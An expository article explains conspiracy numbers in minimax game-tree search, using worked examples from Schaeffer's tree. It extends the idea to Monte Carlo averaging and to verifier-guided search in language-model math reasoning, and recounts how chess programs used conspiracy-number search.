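# Conspiracy numbers as a measure of how many evaluations an adversary must corrupt

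## What does a conspiracy number count?

A conspiracy number measures how hard it is to change the result of a game-playing program's search by changing the scores that produced it. The program plays out possible moves, scores the positions at the edge of its search, and combines the scores into one value for the current position. The conspiracy number of some other value is the smallest number of those scores that would have to change for the combined value to become that other value. If the conspiracy number is 40, forty scores would have to change together, as if they had conspired, which is where the name comes from. The computer scientist David McAllester described the idea in a 1985 technical report at MIT and then in the journal article *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search* (1988).

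### Game trees, minimax and evaluators

The games in question, such as chess, checkers and Go, have two players who both see the whole board. They involve no chance, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A game tree shows how such a game can continue. The current position is the root, each legal move leads from a position to one of its children, and a position with no children in the tree is a leaf. By convention, the player is called MAX and the opponent MIN. Every score is from MAX's point of view, so high scores favor MAX and low scores favor MIN. A position is a MAX node if MAX has the move and a MIN node if MIN does.

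Minimax computes the root's score from the scores of the leaves. *Game Tree Searching by Min / Max Approximation* (Rivest, 1988) defines it in three cases. A leaf where the game is over has the score given by the rules of the game. A MAX node takes the largest value among its children, because MAX will choose the best move available. A MIN node takes the smallest, because MIN will choose the move that is worst for MAX. Applying these cases from the leaves upwards gives every position in the tree a value and also determines a best move at the root.

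Taking a maximum or a minimum copies one of the existing numbers and never produces a new one. The value at the root is therefore always the score of some particular leaf, passed up unchanged through every level. Minimax does not dilute one bad score among many good ones, as averaging the leaves would. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) likewise criticises using minimax on rough estimates, because it does not smooth their errors and repeated maximising tends to make them worse.

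A program that could follow every line to the end of the game would not need estimates. This is possible for tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 legal positions. By the usual approximations, chess has 10^47 positions and Go has 10^170. Plaat calculates that working through chess at a nanosecond per position would take about 10^20 times the age of the universe, so the program has to stop early. *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (2025) defines truncating a game tree at depth d as keeping every position within d moves of the root and dropping the rest. The positions at the cut become leaves although the game is not over there, and the rules of the game supply no score for them.

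An evaluator supplies one instead. It is a function that takes a position and returns a number, with no further look-ahead. The classical chess evaluator is a weighted sum,

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s),

where each f measures some feature of the position s, such as the balance of pieces, the number of available moves or the safety of the king, and each c is the weight of that feature. People chose the features and tuned the weights by hand, and the teams behind the checkers program Chinook and the chess program Deep Blue spent years on the work. A value network does the same job by other means. It is a neural network trained to estimate the chance of winning from a position, and it learns both what to look for and how much weight to give it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, had a learned evaluator of this sort.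 A program can also generate its own training games by playing against itself.

Any evaluator's scores are exact only where the game is over. Other leaf evaluations are estimates, and since the root value is a copy of one leaf evaluation, it is an estimate too. The root value alone doesn't show how much it depends on any one leaf. Two trees can both have a root value of 3, but raising it to 10 might take one changed leaf in the first tree and fifty in the second.

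### The definition and the two recursions

McAllester proposed the conspiracy number to measure the accuracy of the root value in an incomplete tree. It counts the leaves whose values must change to change the root value by a given amount. Vu, Ishitobi and colleagues, in *Using Conspiracy Numbers for Improving Move Selection in Minimax Game-Tree Search*, define it by a target value, which is easier to work with. The conspiracy number of a value v in a given tree is the minimum number of leaves, called conspirators, that must change for the root to take the value v.

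A tree has a separate conspiracy number for each value the root could take. The definition doesn't limit how far a conspirator's value can move, so a leaf that changes slightly and a leaf that swings from lost to won each count as one.

Two recursions find the minimum in one pass from the leaves to the root. This avoids testing every set of leaves, of which a tree with only thirty leaves has about a billion. The first recursion computes the least number of leaves below a node that must change for the node's value to be v or more. The second computes the least number that must change for its value to be v or less.

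| Node | Cost of raising it to v | Cost of lowering it to v |
|---|---|---|
| Any node already at v or beyond it | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf, game not over | 1 | 1 |
| Leaf, game over | infinite | infinite |
| MAX node | minimum over its children | sum over its children |
| MIN node | sum over its children | minimum over its children |

The first row that fits a node applies to it. The conspiracy number is the smallest number of leaf evaluations that must change to raise the root to a target above its current value, or to lower it to a target below.

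The sums and minimums follow from how the two players choose. A MAX node has the value of its highest child, so raising it to v requires raising only one child to v. The number of evaluations to corrupt is therefore the minimum over the children. A MIN node has the value of its lowest child, so every child below v must be raised, and the numbers for those children add. Lowering a node reverses the rules. All the high children of a MAX node must come down, so their numbers add, whereas a MIN node falls as soon as one child does, so the minimum applies.

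To make a position look better for MAX, a conspiracy has to make only one move look good at each of MAX's turns, but at each of MIN's turns the position must look good after every reply. To make the position look worse for MAX, the conspiracy has to make every move MAX might choose look bad, which takes only one strong reply by MIN to each.

A leaf's conspiracy number is infinite only when the game is over there. The rules fix the score of a checkmate, for example, so no deeper search or better evaluator will change it. One infinite term makes a sum infinite, so a single finished game among MIN's replies can prevent conspirators from using the whole branch. An infinite term doesn't affect a minimum if another child has a finite number, because the conspirators can use that child instead.

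The recursions compute how many leaves must change to bring the root to at least v (or at most v), and this always equals the number needed to reach v exactly, as the definition requires. Given a smallest set of leaves that can raise the root to v or more, we can set each of them to exactly v, and the root still reaches v. It cannot go past v, because the only leaves above v are unchanged, and they did not raise the root above v before.

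### A worked example

The usual illustration is a tree that Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who worked on chess and checkers programs, used in his paper *Conspiracy Numbers*. The University of Alberta's *AI Publications 1989* dates the paper to 1989, with a journal version in 1990. The tree is two moves deep, with two moves for each side:

```
               A = 3   (MAX)
              /             \
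     B = 2  (MIN)         C = 3  (MIN)
       /     \              /     \
   D = 5   E = 2        F = 3   G = 4
```

B takes the smaller of 5 and 2, C takes the smaller of 3 and 4, and A takes the larger of 2 and 3. The 3 at the root is F's score.

Suppose the target is 4. D is already 5, so it doesn't need to change, but E is 2, so it does. B is a MIN node, so we add the number of changes its children need, which gives 0 + 1 = 1. C also needs one change, because F must change but G is already 4. The root is a MAX node, so we take the minimum of 1 and 1. The conspiracy number is therefore 1, and the conspirator can be either E or F.

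For a target of 5, B still needs only one leaf to change, E, because D is already high enough. C needs two, because G now falls short as well as F. The root takes the smaller of these numbers, so its conspiracy number is 1, and E is the only leaf that can raise it to 5 alone. For a target of 6 or more, D also falls short, so B and C each need two leaves to change. The root's conspiracy number is then 2, because either D and E must rise together or F and G must.

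To lower the root's value, all its children must be at or below the target, so the numbers of leaves that must change under each child are added together. For a target of 2, B is already low enough and needs no changes. C is a MIN node, so lowering either of its leaves is enough. The total is 0 + 1 = 1, with F or G as the conspirator. For a target of 1 or less, B must also be lowered, so one of D or E must change as well as one of F or G, for a total of 2.

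| Root value wanted | Cost at B | Cost at C | Conspiracy number at A | Conspirators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | D or E, together with F or G |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | F or G |
| 3 (present value) | – | – | 0 | none |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | min(1, 1) = 1 | E or F |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | min(1, 2) = 1 | E |
| 6 or more | 2 | 2 | min(2, 2) = 2 | D and E, or F and G |

*Critical Position Identification in Games and Its Application to Speculative Play* (Khalid, Yusof and colleagues) gives the same numbers and conspirators for the root. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Conspiracy Numbers* page also gives the tables for B and C.

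The root takes its value from F, but the table shows that changing E or G alone can also change it. Lowering G can bring the root down to 2, and raising E, which sits under the move MAX does not prefer, can lift the root further than raising F can. D is the only leaf that cannot change the root by itself. If D rises, E still keeps B at 2, and if D falls, C still keeps the root at 3.

The table also shows how far changing one leaf can move the root, however large the change. If E rises to a million, B becomes 5, because MIN will then choose D. If F drops to minus a million, the root becomes 2, because MAX will then choose B. Changing one leaf can therefore move the root only to values between 2 and 5, while changing two can move it without limit in either direction.

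Finished games tighten these limits because their scores can't change. If E were a finished game with a score of 2, nothing could raise B. The root could still reach 4 through F, but reaching 5 would require changing both F and G, so the conspiracy number for 5 would rise from 1 to 2.

The numbers in the table never fall as the target moves away from the present root value in either direction, because any set of leaves that can raise the root to 6 can also raise it to 5. Vu and colleagues note this as a general property. The row can therefore be reduced to two numbers without much loss. McAllester and Deniz Yuret did this in a later version of the idea, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces. They fix a margin δ and count the leaves needed to lower the root by δ and the leaves needed to raise it by δ. In Schaeffer's tree, a margin of 1 gives one conspirator each way. A margin of 2 gives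 two conspirators down and one up, so at that margin the root value is better protected against being too high than against being too low.

### How large the numbers get

Real search trees have far more than four leaves, and their conspiracy numbers can be much larger, but the minimums keep them well below the number of leaves. Suppose every position offers w moves, the look-ahead is d moves deep, and MAX moves first, so the tree has w^d leaves. Raising the root requires changing one child at each MAX node and at most all the children at each MIN node, so the count is multiplied by w only at every second level. Plaat works out the size of subtrees with this shape, which gives a ceiling of w^⌊d/2⌋ conspirators to raise the root and w^⌈d/2⌉ to lower it, where the brackets round d/2 down and up. In Schaeffer's tree, with w = 2 and d = 2, both ceilings are 2, and the numbers in the table reach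 them. With ten moves per position and a look-ahead of six, the tree has a million leaves, and no conspiracy needs more than a thousand of them.

At odd depths the two ceilings differ. With ten moves per position and a look-ahead of five, raising the root takes at most 100 conspirators and lowering it takes at most 1,000, because MAX has three turns in the tree and MIN has two. In the extreme case, a look-ahead of one move, a single leaf can always raise the root, while lowering it may take every leaf. Vu and colleagues used only even depths so that the numbers above and below the root value would be comparable.

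Khalid and colleagues recorded conspiracy numbers in games of tic-tac-toe between programs with different look-ahead. On the opening move, the largest number at the root was 8 for a program looking two moves ahead and 648 for one looking six moves ahead, while the smallest rose from 1 to 13. A six-move tree from the empty board has up to 60,480 leaves, and 648 is about one per cent of that. All the programs used the same simple scoring rule, so the higher counts at greater depth reflect a bigger tree, and counts from different depths are not directly comparable.

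### From conspirators to corrupted evaluations

In McAllester's setting, a leaf's value changed because the program searched deeper below it and the new leaves gave a different result, not because anyone tampered with it. McAllester used conspiracy numbers to decide where to extend the search next. According to Khalid and colleagues, he concluded that the more conspirators a change needs, the less likely it is.

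The arithmetic does not depend on why a leaf changes, so a conspiracy number can also be read as the number of evaluations an adversary must corrupt. The adversary might be someone who can alter the scores directly, but more often it is the opponent in the game, who cannot touch the evaluator but can steer towards positions where its scores are wrong. In Schaeffer's tree, an adversary who wants the root to come out at 5 needs one wrong evaluation, the one at E, and an adversary who wants 6 needs two.

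The root value can change without changing the move the program plays. If F rises to 4, for example, the program still plays the move to C. An adversary who wants to change the move needs a different count, the decision conspiracy number, which is the least number of leaf evaluations that must change for another move to come out best.

A conspiracy number can also count the same evaluation more than once, because one position can appear at several leaves. In chess, the moves c4, d5, d4 and the moves d4, d5, c4 lead to the same position, so a tree three moves deep has that position at two leaves, one under each of White's first moves. To lower the root's value, a conspiracy has to lower the values of both first moves. If it does so through the reply d5 in each case, the sum at the root includes the shared position twice, even though one wrong evaluation would change both leaves. Programs commonly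 keep a table of positions they have already searched, which makes it easy to detect the repeats, so they can be merged in the count.

Positions that differ on the board but are misjudged for the same reason are harder to merge. The recursions count every unfinished leaf as 1, regardless of which other leaves have already changed. When a value network does the scoring, it uses the same learned weights for D, E, F and G. The conspiracy number for a root value of 6 is 2, but the adversary has two separate tasks only if whatever makes the network overrate D does not also make it overrate E.

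## What does the count guarantee when some evaluations are wrong?

If a search produces a wrong root value, the number of wrong leaf evaluations is at least the conspiracy number. This holds whatever caused the errors, even if a single defect in the evaluator caused them all. The likelihood of that many errors can't be determined from the count alone.

### Why a wrong root needs that many wrong leaves

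A leaf's true value is the score it would get if both sides played perfectly from there. If a network scores positions by MAX's chance of winning, the true value is 1 for a position MAX wins, 0 for one MAX loses and one half for a draw. Applying minimax to the leaves' true values gives the root's true value.

If the program computes a root value below some threshold v, but the root's true value is v or more, then at least as many leaf evaluations are wrong as the conspiracy number for v. Replacing every wrong evaluation with the true value gives every leaf, and therefore the root, its true value. These replacements raise the root to at least v, and the conspiracy number is the smallest number of leaves that must change to do that. The same argument in reverse covers a root value that is too high. This result is derived here from the definition and is not a published theorem.

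In this form the guarantee means little for a value network, because nearly all its evaluations are slightly wrong. But a MAX node reaches a threshold v if any of its children does, and a MIN node reaches v if all of them do, so whether the root reaches v depends only on which leaves reach v. If v is 0.5, scoring a won position at 0.8 instead of its true value of 1 makes no difference. Overrated leaves can't make the root's value too low, so if the root is scored below v when its true value is at least v, the number of leaves with the same error must be at least the conspiracy number.

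For example, suppose a Go program scores its position at 0.4, and the conspiracy number for 0.5 is 12. If the position is in fact won, the network must have scored at least 12 won positions below 0.5.

An assumed limit on the number of wrong leaves also gives a range for the true root value. In Schaeffer's tree, changing one leaf can only move the root to a value between 2 and 5, so the true root value lies in that range if at most one leaf is wrong.

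Wrong leaves make the root wrong only if there are enough of them in the right places. If all million leaves in the earlier tree are truly below v, the conspiracy number for v is 1,000, so 999 overrated leaves can never raise the root to v, but 1,000 can if they are well placed. Even 999,000 overrated leaves may fail, because MIN needs only one good reply at each turn, and 1,000 correct leaves are enough to cover one reply to everything MAX might try. Between those two numbers, the result depends on which leaves are wrong, and an adversary who can choose them needs far fewer than one who can't.

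*Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) carries out the replacement step of the proof as an experiment. It studies drafting in online battle games, where teams choose their characters before play starts and a learned model scores the resulting teams. The experiment used artificial worlds in which the true value of every team is available. The researchers replaced the learned values in the search with the true ones, kept everything else fixed and measured the improvement. The model's errors had lowered the search's results by 1.6 points in the main set of worlds, with almost no loss in some worlds and up to 6 points in others. The loss vanished in worlds drawn from the same class of networks as the model. The experiment measures how much damage the errors did, whereas the conspiracy number gives a minimum for how many errors there were.

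### Moves that the search leaves out

The proof assumes that the search considers every legal move at every position above the leaves. If it doesn't, the root can be wrong even if every leaf is right. Suppose MAX had a third move at the root of Schaeffer's tree, truly worth 9, and the program skipped it. The program would still compute 3, and correcting the four leaves would not reveal the mistake.

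Skipping moves for only one side breaks the guarantee in only one direction. If the program leaves out some of MAX's moves but none of MIN's, the root value can be too low even when every leaf is correct, but it can be too high only if at least as many leaves are wrong as the count indicates.

Real programs skip much of the search, and some of this skipping is safe. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes two methods used by the chess program Stockfish. Alpha-beta pruning preserves the guarantee because it cuts a branch only when the scores already found prove that the branch can't affect the result. Null-move pruning assumes that passing the turn would be worse than any real move, and it preserves the guarantee only where that assumption is true. The assumption fails in positions where every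 available move does harm, so programs use simple rules to avoid null-move pruning there.

Even safe pruning lowers the count, because the skipped leaves have unknown scores. To keep the guarantee, the program has to treat those leaves as if they already had the scores that most help the adversary. In Schaeffer's tree, a program that looks at C first and then at E can skip D, because E's score of 2 already makes B worse than C. With D scored at 5, raising the root to 6 takes two conspirators. With D unseen, the program can guarantee only one, because D might have scored 9, and changing E would then be enough. Establishing a high conspiracy number therefore requires evaluating leaves that don't affect the choice of move.

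### From the value to the move

A player usually cares more about the move than the root value. The decision conspiracy number, which counts the leaves needed to change the move, has a precedent in computer chess. Lorenz, Rottmann and colleagues (1995) introduced Controlled Conspiracy-Number Search, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Conspiracy Number Search* page defines that method's "extended conspiracy numbers" the same way.

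The number follows from the two recursions. A move flips when the favorite falls below a rival or the rival rises above it, or when they meet somewhere in between. For a favorite f, a rival r and a meeting point v, the cost is

(cost of lowering f to v) + (cost of raising r to v).

The two counts add because the leaves below f and the leaves below r are different. The decision conspiracy number is the smallest total over all rivals and all meeting points. This formula is also derived, and it treats a tie as a flip, which is the cautious choice. Between the rival's score and the favorite's, the counts change only at leaf values, so only those values need testing as meeting points.

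An adversary can sometimes change fewer leaves by moving both moves' values to a point in between than by moving one value the whole way. Suppose lowering the favorite from 0.7 to 0.5 takes one changed leaf, and lowering it to 0.3 takes three. Suppose also that raising the rival from 0.3 to 0.5 takes one, and raising it to 0.7 takes three. Moving either value the whole way then takes three changed leaves, while moving both to 0.5 takes two.

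In Schaeffer's tree the decision conspiracy number is 1, because a higher E or a lower F is enough to make B look better than C. A slightly larger tree, T, separates the costs:

```
                    root  (MAX)
             /                      \
      a = 0.7  (MIN)           b = 0.3  (MIN)
       /        \               /        \
    (MAX)      (MAX)         (MAX)      (MAX)
   3 leaves   3 leaves      3 leaves   3 leaves
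    at 0.7     at 0.7        at 0.3     at 0.3
```

MAX can play a or b, MIN has two replies to each, and MAX then has three moves after each reply. The program plays a.

| Change wanted in T | Leaves that must change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise b to 0.7 or more | One after each of the two replies to b | 2 |
| Lower a to 0.3 or less | All three after one reply to a | 3 |
| Make the program play b | As for raising b | 2 |
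| Lower the root value to 0.3 | As for lowering a | 3 |
| Lower the root value below 0.3 | All three after one reply to a, and all three after one reply to b | 6 |

Raising b requires changing fewer evaluations than lowering a, because MAX moves last in T and chooses among three moves. The decision conspiracy number of T is 2.

The guarantee applies to moves as well as values. If b is truly better than a but the program plays a, replacing the wrong evaluations with true values makes b the preferred move. So at least two leaves must have been wrong.

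An adversary can change the move in T while barely changing the root value. Raising one leaf after each reply to b from 0.3 to 0.71 is enough to make the program play b, which is worth only 0.3, while the root value rises from 0.70 to 0.71. Anyone who checks only whether the root value looks plausible will miss this. A second result in *Searching Beyond the Data* fits the same pattern. When the researchers redrew the outcomes in each world and retrained the model on them, the errors led the search to worse choices but did not inflate its estimate of their value. The estimate was 0.6 points below the true value of the search's teams, with an interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above.

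A program can compute the count only from the scores it has, which may already be corrupted. Suppose the scores in T as drawn are correct and an adversary changes two of them to make b look best at 0.9. In the corrupted tree, lowering one of the two false scores makes a the best move again, so the program computes a decision conspiracy number of 1. To make b look as secure as the correct choice, with a count of 2, the adversary needs two false scores after each reply to b, four in all. A low count on the chosen move is therefore a useful warning, but a high count doesn't rule out corruption. It means only that an adversary would have had to corrupt more evaluations to make a bad move look that secure.

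### Averages instead of minimax

Monte Carlo tree search combines leaf evaluations in another way, and the count changes with it. As Plaat explains, it averages scores instead of applying minimax, and it decides as it goes which parts of the tree to explore. In AlphaZero, each visit starts at the root and follows moves that have a high average score so far, a high probability according to the network, or few earlier visits. When the visit reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program includes that score in the average of every position along the path. If R is the new score and n is the number of visits including this one, the average Q changes by

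(R − Q) / n.

With scores from 0 to 1, changing one leaf evaluation can move an average over n visits by at most 1/n. Suppose the favorite and its rival have 400 visits each, and their averages are 0.1 apart. To close the gap from one side, an adversary has to change that side's scores by a total of 0.1 × 400 = 40. That takes about 40 corrupted leaves if each score goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and 80 if each can move by only 0.5. For tree T, with one visit to each leaf, the same arithmetic gives 4 corrupted leaves, compared with 2 under minimax. These counts come from the averaging rule, not from an experiment, and they assume that the visits stay the same.

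Under averaging, the adversary also has to supply a certain total amount of error. A conspiracy number ignores how far each leaf moves, so the number of wrong leaves is a poor summary of how much went wrong in an average. The forty units could come from forty leaves that are completely wrong, or from all 400 leaves being wrong by 0.1 in the same direction. An error of 0.1 on one evaluation would be easy to miss. A bias of that size on every leaf can also flip a close decision under minimax, but there the conspiracy number at least counts a smaller set of leaves that would be enough to flip it.

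Silver and colleagues give the usual argument for averaging, which is that a neural network may introduce spurious errors, and these tend to cancel out when the search averages over a large subtree, whereas minimax passes the biggest errors up to the root. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, yet lost none of their 100 chess games. But the match doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the two programs also had different evaluators. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, had earlier combined averaging with the handmade evaluator of the program GNU Chess. Even with 50,000 visits per move, this combination was only about as strong as minimax looking two moves ahead with the same evaluator.

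Errors cancel only if they point in different directions. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) states this condition in a theorem about the benefit of averaging distinct evaluations. The theorem assumes that the errors of different paths through the tree are uncorrelated and average to zero apart from the evaluator's bias, which may remain after averaging. It also treats repeated visits along one path as sharing one error. If ten of the 400 visits return the same evaluation, corrupting it moves the average by up to 10/400, so the adversary needs fewer separate errors than if every visit returned a separate evaluation.

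A rarely visited move needs even less total error to catch up. If the rival has only 20 visits and its average is 0.1 behind, a total change of 2 closes the gap, rather than 40. This alone doesn't change AlphaZero's move in a match, because it plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average, but it does attract more visits to the rival. The early errors change the move played only if the network also overrates the new positions, which keeps the rival's average high and can let it collect the most visits. If the network scores those positions correctly, the rival's average falls again and the favorite recovers.

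The search may also take a long time to recover from an early mistake, as Ramanujan and colleagues showed. In their analysis a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If a position has an average of m after N visits, and every later visit returns a win, the number of further visits needed to bring the average up to a target τ is

N × (τ − m) / (1 − τ).

After 100 visits with an average of 0, reaching 0.7 takes 233 wins in a row. After 1,000 visits with the same average, it takes 2,333. The more often the search visits misleading positions, the more correct evaluations it needs to outweigh them.

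Ramanujan and colleagues also ran the search on artificial trees in which one first move led to a forced win for MAX and the other to a forced loss. The losing move looked more promising at first because its side of the tree had better scores on average. Where MAX's win was close to the root and MIN's was deep, the search needed about 560 visits to settle on the winning move if its first few samples favored that move, and about 3,800 if they favored the other. Where both wins were deep, it needed 30,000 and 33,000 visits, so early luck made little difference. A wrong evaluation delays the search most when it hides something the search would otherwise have found quickly.

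The figure of forty corrupted leaves is therefore an estimate for a fixed set of visits, not a guarantee like the one for minimax. A corrupted evaluation can redirect later visits, so an adversary who exploits this may need fewer than forty. More visits usually help, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that no practical amount of search made a Go program fully robust.

### Searches without an opponent

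MIN nodes protect a minimax tree against a root value that is too high, because the number of evaluations an adversary must corrupt to raise a MIN node is the sum of the numbers for its children. Many searches, such as those for planning a route or solving a puzzle, have no MIN nodes because the program makes every choice itself. Every node above the leaves is then a MAX node, where the number is the minimum over the children. Corrupting one evaluation is therefore always enough to raise the root, however many leaves the tree has, as long as at least one of them has an estimated score.

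If MAX also chose the replies in T, a single leaf after b scored at 0.8 would make the program play b, even if the other eleven leaves were correct. Lowering the root would still require lowering all six leaves after a. A search without an opponent is thus well protected against missing a good option because of underrated leaves, but one overrated leaf is always enough to mislead it.

Language models use searches of this kind to solve mathematics problems. The model writes a solution one step at a time, proposing several candidates for each step. Each unfinished solution is a position in the tree. The same verifier, a second model trained to judge unfinished solutions, scores every position, and the search continues from the best.

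Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether verifier-guided search works better than sampling, which means generating many complete solutions independently. At each step, their search generated K candidates and kept the b that a verifier scored highest. They used two seven-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and MATH, a harder set. Some verifiers estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer, and others judged whether each step was correct. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution was right.

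An unfinished solution is valid if it can still lead to the right answer. The search keeps b candidates at each step, so it loses every valid one if b invalid ones outrank them all. An adversary can cause this by raising b invalid candidates to the top or by lowering all the valid ones. The conspiracy count is therefore at most b or the number of valid candidates, whichever is smaller. On a hard problem there may be only one valid candidate, and then one wrong evaluation is enough even if the search keeps eight. Generating more candidates while keeping the same number doesn't raise the limit of b, but it gives the verifier more invalid solutions to overrate.

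The results fit this count. With one solution per problem, verifier-guided search was well ahead of sampling, by more than 20 percentage points in one comparison. With 32 solutions it was behind in every setting, by about 5 to 10 points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 on MATH. Raising K while keeping b at eight did not help and sometimes reduced coverage. Yu and colleagues traced 77 to 89 per cent of the failures with one type of verifier to the search discarding all the valid unfinished solutions it had generated. In the rest, the search had failed to generate a valid one at some step, like a game program that leaves out a legal move. Discarding was also more common where valid candidates were scarce.

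The experiment also found that search fell further behind sampling on unfamiliar problems. On the hardest level of MATH, with 32 solutions, search guided by a verifier of that type trailed sampling by 24 points when the training problems had included that level and by 33 points when they hadn't. The verifiers started from the same weights as the models that wrote the solutions, so they could easily have the same gaps in what they had learned.

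Two features of the study limit the result. Coverage gives sampling credit for any correct solution among the 32, but someone without an answer key would still have to pick one, probably with a verifier. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger verifiers would fail less often. Even so, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, still lists unreliable scoring as one of the field's two main bottlenecks and notes that additional search can lower accuracy.

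Relying less on the ranking helps. Yu and colleagues tried choosing candidates at random, giving higher-scored ones better odds, and this raised the share of steps at which a valid solution survived by 2 to 12 points. An overrated candidate is then more likely to survive than lower-scored ones, but not certain to. They also tried completing each unfinished solution once and scoring the result. Using this score entirely in place of the original brought a gain of 2 to 6 points, although the same verifier scored the completed solutions.

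An exact check on finished answers gives stronger protection. If the task is to write a formal proof, a proof checker can accept or reject it by fixed rules, just as the rules of chess settle a checkmate. That score counts as impossible to corrupt, so a false proof can't pass because a verifier rated it highly. The verifier can still discard steps that would have led to a correct proof.

A verifier can mislead a long search without making any large error. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analysed a program that writes a string of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is equally good. The program picks each letter at random in proportion to the verifier's scores, and the verifier slightly overrates strings that end in a. If it overrates them by 10 per cent, the program writes a about 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. Over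 10,000 letters that gives about 238 too many, when chance alone would usually produce a difference of around 50, so the strings as a whole look nothing like a fair sample. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a program which sometimes deletes its latest letters and tries again can avoid this build-up for a broad class of verifier errors. Deleting letters lets the program use later scores to correct earlier mistakes.

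## How did chess programs use conspiracy numbers to direct their search?

McAllester wanted a program to use the conspiracy number to guide its search, as well as to measure how fragile a finished search was. If changing the values of a few leaves could overturn the result, the program should search further below those leaves before choosing a move. *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search* therefore describes growing the tree in whatever way most increases the number of leaves that must change to alter the root's value.

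### Conspiracy-number search, step by step

Vu and colleagues describe the procedure with two settings. The threshold T is the largest number of conspirators that still leaves a root value plausible. The width W is the number of plausible values the program will tolerate when it stops. The search then runs as a loop:

1. Compute the conspiracy number of every value the root could take, and keep the values that need T conspirators or fewer.
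2. If no more than W values remain, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick the highest or the lowest remaining value. Conspiracy numbers grow with distance from the present root value, so the values at the ends of the range are the nearest to being implausible.
4. Expand one of that value's conspirators, which means adding the moves from that position to the tree and scoring the new leaves. Then return to step 1.

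Vu and colleagues illustrate the loop on Schaeffer's four-leaf tree, with T and W both set to 1. The root value is 3, and the values from 2 to 5 each need at most one conspirator, so four values are plausible and the search continues. Suppose the program picks 2, which the root would take if either F or G fell far enough. The program expands F, where MAX has the move, and finds two moves that both score 3. Lowering F to 2 now requires changing two leaves, but changing G alone can still lower the root to 2. The program therefore expands G as well and finds two moves that both score 4. The value 2 now needs two conspirators, so it drops out of the plausible range.

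Ruling out a root value of 5 takes more work. E is the only leaf that could change the root to 5 by itself, and MAX has the move there too, so after one expansion a single overrated move could still raise E enough. The program has to add MIN's replies to those moves before the conspiracy number for 5 can rise above 1. An expansion can also change the root value. If one of the new moves at E scored 6, B would be worth 5, and the program would prefer B to C.

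When the loop stops, minimax guarantees that the root's true value lies within the final range unless more than T leaf evaluations are wrong. However, a single defect in the evaluator could cause all of those errors.

### Why the trees grow deep and narrow

When MAX has several good moves, lowering the node's value requires a change below each of them. The conspiracy numbers for these moves add up and soon pass the threshold, so the search can stop early in quiet positions with many reasonable moves. If only one move is good, the node's number is just that move's number, and the program has to follow the move until MAX has a real alternative or the game ends. A chess exchange in which each capture forces a recapture produces a long line of this kind.

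When a move at the top of the tree looks bad, many leaf values would have to change before it could become the best move. The program therefore soon stops expanding positions below it and works on the few moves still in contention.

All this depends on the scores being different. If every position has ten moves and every leaf has the same score, no line looks more forced than another, and the number of conspirators depends only on how far ahead the program has looked. In a full tree six moves deep, it takes 1,000 conspirators to change the root's score in either direction, so a threshold of 999 amounts to a depth limit of six. A program that spreads its expansions evenly then gets the same result as an ordinary fixed-depth search, which alpha-beta pruning can produce with much less computation.

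The evaluator therefore determines which positions the program searches as well as how it scores them. If the evaluator underrates every leaf after a good move, that move seems to need a large conspiracy, and the program stops searching it.

### Problems in practice

Vu and colleagues list five analyses of the method published between 1989 and 1994. Schaeffer wrote three of them, one alone, one with Norbert Klingbeil and one with Lisa Lister. The analyses exposed drawbacks and proposed improvements, but the method had little success afterwards.

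One drawback was the number of values to track. Schaeffer's small tree uses a handful of whole numbers, but a chess program that scores in hundredths of a pawn, up to ten pawns either way, has 2,001 possible values. Good positional play needs such fine distinctions, but the Chessprogramming wiki describes conspiracy-number search as inefficient and unstable with them. This is unsurprising, because even a shift of one hundredth of a pawn counts as a change under the definition, and almost any expansion can cause one.

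Scoring a leaf also took a lot of computation. Chess programs usually follow captures and other violent moves to a calm position before they apply the evaluator, a step called quiescence search. Alpha-beta gives the program bounds that let it stop most of this work early. The first versions of conspiracy-number search had no such bounds, and they also had to keep the tree in memory and traverse it repeatedly. *Parallel Game-Tree Search with Conspiracy Numbers* reports that a version that scored a position's successors in parallel ran only 4.5 times faster on ten processors, held back by slow tree traversal.

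Van der Meulen (1990) proposed three improvements to conspiracy-number search and found two sample trees on which it did at least as well as SSS*, an algorithm that researchers then considered superior to alpha-beta. But van der Meulen described the use of conspiracy-number search in tournament programs as "somewhat restricted".

Vu and colleagues suspected that programs had relied too much on one conspiracy number at a time. They combined the numbers for all values into an adjusted score, weighting each value by 1 divided by its conspiracy number, and used that score to choose moves in Othello. With one of two handmade evaluators, the program that used the adjustment most beat plain alpha-beta by 28 points to 12. With the other evaluator, it lost 19 to 21. In matches between programs with different evaluators, the adjustment did not help the first evaluator. Its plain alpha-beta version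 scored 59.5 points out of 120, while the version that used the adjustment most scored 50. Conspiracy numbers may carry useful information about a position, but these matches don't establish a reliable way to extract it.

### A separate depth for each side

McAllester and Yuret returned to alpha-beta and changed how it measures depth. Their argument uses the idea of a strategy, a part of the tree that contains one move for one side at each of its turns and every reply by the other. A strategy for MAX proves a lower bound on the root's value, and a strategy for MIN proves an upper bound. Alpha-beta looks for a strategy for each side such that the two bounds are equal.

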